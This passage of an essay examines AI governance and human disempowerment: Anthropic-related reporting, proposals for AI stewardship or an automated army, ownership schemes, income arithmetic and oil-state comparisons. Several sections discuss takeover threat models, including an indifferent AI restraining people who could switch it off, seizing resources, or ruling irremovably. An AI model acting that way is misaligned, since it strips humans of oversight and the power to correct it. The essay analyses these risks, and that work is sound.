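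Citing anonymous sources, Mills (2026) reported in the November 25 Axios article *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* that many people inside Anthropic think humanity should give some decision-making power to superintelligent AI. Anthropic answered that Amodei has often called for human control and that the company trains Claude not to undermine oversight.

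The report also cited an old company slide and several of Amodei's earlier remarks, which are weaker evidence than they first appear. According to Mills, the slide described Anthropic's vision as a "utopia ruled by god in a box." As *Obsolete* quotes it, co-founder Jared Kaplan asked what the company's vision for a better world was and put that phrase in parentheses. He might have meant it as an answer, a suggestion or a joke. Mills also mentions Amodei's 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, which describes an economy where AI systems hand out resources according to what they think people should be rewarded for. Amodei offered this as one of several possible future economies and warned that all of them could have serious problems.

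Amodei called the claim absurd the same day, in a post that NDTV Profit's *Dario Amodei Calls 'Human Free Will' Claims About AI 'Absurd'* prints in full. He wrote that supporters of autocracy have argued for millennia that it makes better decisions than democracy. Even if they were right, he would not give up self-determination for efficiency, and he thinks the same argument "applies word for word against governance by AI." This is close to Pettit's position. Amodei has a mixed view of letting AI do tasks such as driving a car or designing a drug. He also accused rival executives of repeating slogans about human control while selling much the same products as Anthropic.

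Both accounts could be true, because Amodei was describing his own opinion and Mills was mostly describing the opinions of Amodei's employees. *Anthropic CEO rejects notion that humans should surrender free will to AI* (2026), Ya Libnan's reprint of Axios's follow-up, says people familiar with the company's discussions still called the belief common after Amodei's denial.

Developing a cancer drug is clearly a task rather than a form of governing, but the distinction is much less clear for many things governments do. Deciding who gets parole, which neighborhoods the police patrol or how much interest banks pay could each count as a task. A country could automate all of them one at a time, with good reasons each time, and never hold a vote on whether AI should govern. People would need some way to take each task back and enough trained officials to do it.

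*Against Against Handover* defends some forms of AI rule. Its mildest proposal is an automated army loyal to democracy rather than to any leader, which it defends on the grounds that today's democracies also depend on soldiers who believe in them. The essay calls this "Kemalist AI," presumably after the Turkish army, which saw itself as the guardian of Kemal Atatürk's republic. That army overthrew elected governments in 1960 and 1980, and after the first coup the new regime hanged the prime minister. An automated army that decided for itself when democracy was in danger could also overthrow an elected government.

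Another proposal gives each voter an AI representative that learns her opinions and negotiates with everyone else's representatives. This is the most attractive version, because she can override her representative and vote directly on any issue she cares about. It still requires an army that respects the result, and a representative that doesn't change her opinions to suit somebody else.

### Shares for everyone

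Nick Bostrom's *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025) proposes spreading ownership instead of relying on a trustee. One or more companies would develop AGI under rules set by a government, and people and governments around the world could buy shares. Bostrom also wants stronger corporate governance and protection against seizure by the host country. He admits the plan is very imperfect but thinks it is more practical than an international research project, especially if AGI comes soon.

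A shareholder has a claim she can take to court, and foreign governments with large holdings would have a reason to defend that claim and some means of doing so. But people buy shares with money, so those with the least to lose in an automated economy would also own the least of it. Shares may also give their owners little control. Anyone with a brokerage account could buy stock in Anthropic's public offering, but the company warned buyers that they "generally will not be able to affect the outcome of any matter." At the expected valuation of $1.5 trillion, an equal share for every person alive would have been worth about $180 and come with no real say.

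Even if Bostrom's plan spread votes as widely as dividends, whoever voted on behalf of people with tiny holdings would be a trustee again.

### Removing a steward who is wrong

The designs differ most in who could act against a steward and what that person could find out first.

| Design | Who can remove the steward? | Does the power expire? | Can outsiders inspect it? | What if it is wrong about people's good? |
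|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's trust | Fellow trustees; founders and employees may be able to overrule it | No | Public filings, but not the trustees' discussions | The trustees or founders have to notice and change course |
| OpenAI Foundation | Its own board; a state can go to court | No | State attorneys general can demand records | A court can enforce the purpose but rarely corrects bad judgment |
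| Several democracies | Voters in the member countries | At elections | Legislatures and rival members, if secrecy rules allow | Voters can change their government; people elsewhere can't |
| An AI system | Nobody, unless people keep the power to replace it | Only if people build that in | Only as far as people can check its reasoning | The mistake could be permanent |
| Open global investment | Shareholders, according to their votes | No, but owners can sell | Company accounts and audits | Shareholders can change directors; people without shares can't |

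An expiry date helps only if somebody can enforce it. The Roman Republic normally limited dictators to six months, but Julius Caesar, backed by an army, took the office for life in 44 BC. Without an expiry date, a steward's commitment to serving everyone may fade as trustees are replaced. If each new group has a 95 percent chance of being as committed as the last, the chance that the commitment survives 14 changes is less than half. An AI steward might avoid this by never changing, but then it couldn't learn from its mistakes. The safest arrangement would probably be short terms that lapse unless voters renew them, with human police and soldiers who would enforce the deadline.

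A steward can also do terrible harm while believing it is helping. A 1905 law made an official called the Chief Protector the legal guardian of every Aboriginal child in Western Australia. Officials used such powers to take children from their families, often believing the children would be better off. The parents knew from the start that the policy was wrong, but most couldn't vote and had little hope of winning in court. Australia's parliament did not apologize until 2008.

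## How would people live if they had no leverage?

The Aboriginal parents whose children officials took had no say in government, and their families suffered for it. But people can lose their say and still live well. *AI takeover and human disempowerment* (Bales, 2024) distinguishes three conditions: domination, in which AI systems hold illegitimate power over what people do; incapacitation, in which people can no longer build decent lives; and disenfranchisement, in which humanity no longer influences the course of civilization. Citizens who lost their leverage to human rulers could likewise have no influence but keep good homes, doctors and friends. How they lived would depend on whether those in power cared about them, ignored them or wanted to hurt them.

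### What kindness would cost

Suppose a benevolent ruler wanted to give everyone alive $20,000 a year. For 8.2 billion people, that comes to $164 trillion. The IMF's *World Economic Outlook* (2026) puts world output in 2025 at about $118 trillion, so nobody could pay it today. The share of output the ruler would have to give away is

share = $20,000 × population / world output

With the same population, the share falls to about 14 percent if output grows tenfold, and to 1.4 percent if it grows a hundredfold. Tenfold growth takes more than 90 years at 2.5 percent a year. If output doubled every year, tenfold growth would take less than four years and hundredfold growth less than seven.

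The blogger Scott Alexander concludes that people without leverage would need only slight goodwill from the rich to live well. He first argued this half-jokingly in Astral Codex Ten's *You Have Only X Years To Escape Permanent Moon Ownership*. Since Dario Amodei has pledged to give away 10 percent of his wealth, Alexander reasoned, the worst case under an oligarchy is that you own a moon in one of his galaxies. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 415* estimates that after hundredfold growth, people with no savings could live as well as they do now if the rich shared 1 percent of all wealth. After millionfold growth, 0.0001 percent would be enough. Americans already redistribute about 2 percent of income through charity and 25 percent through government.

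If voters lost the leverage to make a government tax people, the 25 percent would disappear, leaving only the 2 percent that donors give voluntarily. On the formula above, 2 percent of world output would pay everyone $20,000 once output reached about 69 times its present level. Alexander's argument could therefore hold without democracy, but only with enormous growth and donors who would share with the whole world.

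He was writing for well-off people in Silicon Valley who fear joining a "permanent underclass." He grants that workers in the first industries to automate may have a very bad time before the growth arrives. He also calls coups and oligarchy serious concerns, though more for democracy and freedom than for living standards.

Kokotajlo's group, the AI Futures Project, describes life on such payments in *AI 2040*, a scenario about what governments should do. The United States and China agree to delay superintelligence until 2040, but world output still grows roughly 200-fold during the 2030s. By 2036 or 2037, only 8 percent of Americans have jobs. Governments cap growth by selling permits for computing power, and the proceeds fund a citizens' dividend. Kokotajlo says in an interview (Rodriguez and Cox 2026) that people's material needs are more than met, and that robots build new apartment buildings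 for anyone who wants to move. He expects the social side to be much harder to predict.

Citizens in *AI 2040* still have some power. Companies have to publish how they train their models, and dozens of competitors catch up with the leaders, so nobody controls AI systems that others can't match. *AI 2040* describes abundance with checks on the powerful, and gives something like this scenario only a 5 to 20 percent chance of happening.

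### Who might go without

The gains from a country's growth could stay within its borders. In 2024, rich donor countries gave about a third of 1 percent of their national income in official aid. If the United States and China together produced 100 times today's world output and gave the same share to the 6.5 billion people who live elsewhere, each person would get about $6,000 a year, roughly twice India's present output per person. If the two countries produced 10 times today's world total, each person would get about $600.

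Donors may not keep giving even that share. They gave about half a percent in the early 1960s, when they were much poorer, so getting richer hasn't made them more generous. In early 2025, the US government canceled more than 80 percent of its main aid agency's programs within weeks. Most of the people who depended on those programs lived abroad and couldn't vote in US elections.

According to a comment on the forum post *Job-less Utopia*, even *AI 2040* gives non-Americans a smaller dividend, because equal sharing between countries seemed implausible to its planners.

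But other countries might not need so much charity. Benzell, Kotlikoff and Ye (2026), in *The Global Demographic Transition and Its Impact on Economic Power*, simulate an economy in which capital's share of income grows ten times faster than it has recently. In the simulation, the United States produces 25.3 percent of world output in 2100 and China 16.9 percent, leaving about 58 percent for everyone else, which is close to the present split. But foreigners may own many of the machines that produce that output, and a poor country's elite may keep the rest.

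The $20,000 also has to buy as much as it does today, and rising land rents might prevent that. The world has about half an acre of cropland per person, which would rent for about $80 a year at the current American rate of around $160 an acre. Solar farms often pay several times that rate. If companies bid rents up to $40,000 an acre, half an acre would take the whole $20,000, before the cost of farming it. Even at that rent, all the world's cropland would earn only 1.4 percent of an economy 100 times larger than today's.

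AI might find ways to grow food on far less land. A ruler who cared could also reserve farmland or promise people a share of output instead of a fixed sum. All of this is cheap for such a ruler. The danger is greater if nobody is in charge and each company buys the land it can use most profitably.

A payment that seems generous now may also seem stingy later. The forum post *Contra the AI 2040 Epilogue on Permanent Inequality* points out that people in rich countries seldom die of famine, but some still die because they can't afford medicine or a home. It predicts that the poor in a much richer world will still die of things money could have prevented. If people can turn energy into extra years of life, someone with 1,000 galaxies could live about 1,000 times as long as someone with one.

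A government that spends on its people may fall behind its competitors, although a rich one could spend a good deal before it fell far behind. *The Intelligence Curse* disputes the argument that people would be provided for because wealth would be abundant. It says that neither competition nor greed has a natural stopping point, and notes that tensions between countries have risen sharply at a time of record wealth.

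### An indifferent elite and an indifferent AI

Even if the people in power don't care what happens to anyone else, they still need somewhere to live. Humanity uses about 20 terawatts of power. An economy that used 100 times as much, from nuclear reactors or satellites that beamed energy down, would release about 4 watts of heat per square meter of the Earth's surface. That is roughly the warming effect of doubling the carbon dioxide in the air, which would probably raise temperatures by about 3 degrees Celsius. At 1,000 times today's use, most of the planet would be too hot to live on.

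A human elite would need cool, breathable air itself, so it would want to stop heating and polluting the atmosphere well before an AI system that didn't care about people would. Whatever the elite did to protect its own air would also help its neighbors. The AI system would have reason to stop only when its computers overheated.

A human elite also contains many people, and only some of them would need to be generous. After hundredfold growth, everyone could receive $20,000 if one owner in seven gave away a tenth of his income. Some owners would give to help relatives, for religious reasons or to be admired. But if thousands of copies of one AI model held the power and placed no value on human lives, none of them would give, and people would get nothing however large the economy grew.

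The same arithmetic is also a reason for some hope. An AI system that spread through space could get nearly all its energy from beyond Earth, so one that cared about people even slightly could leave the planet alone and give up very little energy.

Bales argues that whether an indifferent AI would harm people depends on its abilities and aims. A moderately capable system might force people to work for it, or restrain them because they could switch it off. It might instead trade with them, as countries often do, because force is risky. A far more capable system would gain little from human labor, and human anger would pose little threat to it, so it wouldn't need to control people. It could still take the resources they live on or change the world in ways they couldn't survive. This is much more likely if its aims cover the whole future and can never be fully satisfied. Bales guesses that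 AI won't seek power insatiably.

Alexander suggests that $25,000 in the stock market would become $2.5 million after hundredfold growth. Such savings would protect people only if the AI systems in charge respected property rights. The forum post *On Owning Galaxies* and the critics quoted in *Dos Capital* doubt that they would. A human elite has more reason to respect small savings, because its own wealth depends on the same property law.

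### Could rule by a few still turn out well?

80,000 Hours considers three reasons why a future with extremely concentrated power might be all right, but doesn't find them especially compelling. The first is that abundance could let most people live better than today's richest, if the rulers allowed it. The second is that rulers certain to stay in power forever would have no rational reason to censor or torture anybody. The third is that the rulers might be unusually capable, or might have taken power reluctantly to end a dangerous race.

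The argument about repression depends on rulers feeling safe. By 1937 Stalin had defeated every organized rival inside the Soviet Union, and over the next two years his police shot nearly 700,000 people. An automated police force might have made him feel safer, but after a lifetime of looking for plots he might also have kept finding them. And a ruler who shares the world with other powers is never completely safe.

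The hope for good rulers seems even weaker. 80,000 Hours thinks people willing to seize power probably have other bad traits, and that even well-meaning ones would be tempted to break their promises when other people's interests became inconvenient. A reluctant ruler would also have to choose a successor, who might not be reluctant.

Abundance doesn't restrain a ruler who wants to hurt people, and it makes his prisons cheaper. The Khmer Rouge killed around a quarter of Cambodia's people between 1975 and 1979, although it needed their labor in the rice fields. That leverage didn't save them, and the killing ended when Vietnam invaded. A regime with no foreign rivals wouldn't face an invasion.

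Kind rulers could also do lasting damage by being sure they were right. 80,000 Hours asks what would have happened if the moral blind spots of the Victorians or the Romans had become permanent policy. A Victorian philanthropist with unlimited money might have housed and fed everyone in the empire but still denied wives the right to leave their husbands.

### How oil states treat people

An essay quoted in Astral Codex Ten's *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* describes the best case as a much richer, more unequal Norway, with AI in place of oil. Oil states are the closest thing we have to an experiment, and how people live varies widely from one to another.

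Output per person is about $87,000 in Norway, $75,000 in Qatar and $33,000 in Kuwait. People in all three live past 80 on average, though the Gulf figures may be inflated because migrants arrive young and healthy and often go home when they fall ill. *Position* is wrong to claim that most citizens of Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. Saudis and Omanis live about as long as Americans.

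Equatorial Guinea shows how badly people without leverage can live. Its oil boom raised output to roughly $20,000 a person by 2008, the same sum as in the calculation above. A 2006 national survey found that about three quarters of the population were poor, and the president's son bought a $30 million mansion in Malibu that year. Life expectancy is still only about 64.

Norway was already a stable democracy when it found oil, whereas Equatorial Guinea had been ruled by Francisco Macías Nguema, who killed or drove into exile about a third of the population in the 1970s. His nephew overthrew him in 1979 and was in power when the oil money arrived in the 1990s. The institutions each country had before oil explain that contrast well, but they don't explain Qatar, which was never a democracy and still looks after its citizens.

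A small population makes it cheaper for a government to be generous, and Qatar has only a few hundred thousand citizens to share its gas money. But a small population doesn't make a government willing to share. Equatorial Guinea had only about a million people at the height of its boom, and most of them saw little of the money.

Fear of revolt explains more of the Gulf states' spending on their citizens. As uprisings spread through the Arab world in 2011, Saudi Arabia announced about $130 billion in new spending on wages, housing and benefits. That year Kuwait gave every citizen 1,000 dinars (about $3,500 at the time) and more than a year of free basic food. The ruler of Equatorial Guinea had less to fear from his people, partly because Moroccan soldiers guarded him for years.

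If AI made every economy rich, other rulers could afford kindness as easily as Qatar's can. Automated police would do the work of the Moroccan guards. Of these explanations, only the older institutions give people without leverage much hope, and only if officials and machines still obey them.

About seven in eight people in Qatar are foreigners, and they do most of the work. The minimum wage is 1,000 riyals a month, about $275, plus food and housing. Citizens get free health care and schooling, and many have comfortable government jobs. Migrants get much less than citizens even though Qatar needs their work more. They have little leverage because employers can send one migrant home and hire another.

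Qatar's example is encouraging for the optimists because it shows that rulers sometimes provide for people they don't need as workers. But Qatari citizens still have leverage, since they serve in the army, belong to families the rulers want on their side, and could cause trouble if the money stopped.

Their benefits also depend on being citizens, and a ruler can change who counts as one. Since Kuwait's emir suspended parliament in May 2024, his government has taken citizenship away from tens of thousands of people, many of them women who had become Kuwaiti by marriage. In Norway, by contrast, foreigners who settle legally normally join the same national insurance scheme as everyone else.

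### Payments that are hard to stop

People who live on someone else's money should ask what it would cost the payer to stop. The answer differs between the main proposals.

| Scheme | How the payer could stop | What it would cost the payer |
|---|---|---|
| Basic income paid from taxes | Pass a smaller budget, or let inflation shrink the payment | Votes, while elections count |
| Public wealth fund | Keep the returns or spend them on something else | Votes, and perhaps a lawsuit |
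| Token tax | Leave the country, or hide the AI use | Sales in that country |
| Individual shares | Withhold dividends, issue new shares or seize the old ones | The trust, and perhaps the income, of large shareholders |

Alaska has tried something close to the first two. Stanford HAI's *Radical Proposal* notes that the state has paid residents an annual oil dividend since 1982. The money comes from a public fund. In 2016 the governor, Bill Walker, cut the payment roughly in half, to about $1,000, and the state's supreme court ruled the next year that he could. The cut did hurt him politically. Two years later he abandoned his campaign for reelection, and the winner had promised to restore the full dividend. Yet the dividend was $1,000 again in 2025, even though Alaskans had kept their votes throughout.

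A government can also let inflation erode a payment instead of cutting it openly. In 2010, Iran began paying nearly everyone 455,000 rials a month, then worth about $45. It left the amount unchanged for more than a decade, while inflation made it almost worthless.

New proposals have the same weakness. CIP's *Built on Shared Knowledge* describes an OpenAI plan for a public wealth fund that would give Americans an automatic stake in AI companies. It also describes an AI dividend that the congressional candidate Alex Bores proposed as insurance for workers who lose their jobs. Both would rely on future governments to keep paying. In *The Missing Institution*, Yelizarova argues for a global dividend system, which would reach people whom national schemes leave out, but those people could not vote for the governments that paid for it.

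A token tax collects money from AI companies as they sell AI use. In *Position*, a company that charges a customer $1 for AI use owes $0.10 under a 10 percent tax. The cloud provider that runs the model checks the company's token count. If the provider can't verify the count, it charges a standard amount for that kind of model, much as Norway has used standard prices to tax oil. If that fails too, auditors look inside the system.

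Countries would collect the tax where people use the AI, so moving a data center abroad wouldn't avoid it. Kenya could tax Kenyans' use of an American model. The American company could stop paying only by giving up its Kenyan customers, which might not cost it much. The US government could also intervene. *Position* notes that the US threatened tariffs against countries that taxed American digital services, and suggests that groups of countries adopt the tax together. Businesses could avoid the tax by running free models on their own machines, a problem the paper leaves to future research.

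To pay everyone $20,000 from a 10 percent token tax, a government would need $200,000 of taxable AI sales per person. People living on the payment couldn't buy nearly that much, so most of the revenue would have to come from rich people's purchases. The exemption for sales between businesses might also leave most AI use untaxed. A token tax could help a government through a transition, but it is unlikely to support people who have no other income.

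Individual shares give people something they own, but they can lose it by selling. In the 1990s, Russia gave its citizens vouchers for shares in state companies. Many sold them cheaply, and within a decade a few rich men controlled the companies. *Contra the AI 2040 Epilogue on Permanent Inequality* would therefore forbid people to sell, lease or borrow against their shares of resources in space, just as the law forbids them to sell their organs. It would also hold back most of those resources for later rounds of distribution. A commenter objected that people could clone themselves to claim more, and the author suggested counting a person's clones as one person.

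Shares do best on the test when ordinary people hold the same kind as the rich. A company that stopped paying dividends would then hurt its largest owners too, and they could replace the board. A ruler with an automated army could get around this by canceling only the small holdings. Large shareholders would have reason to object if they thought he might cancel theirs next.
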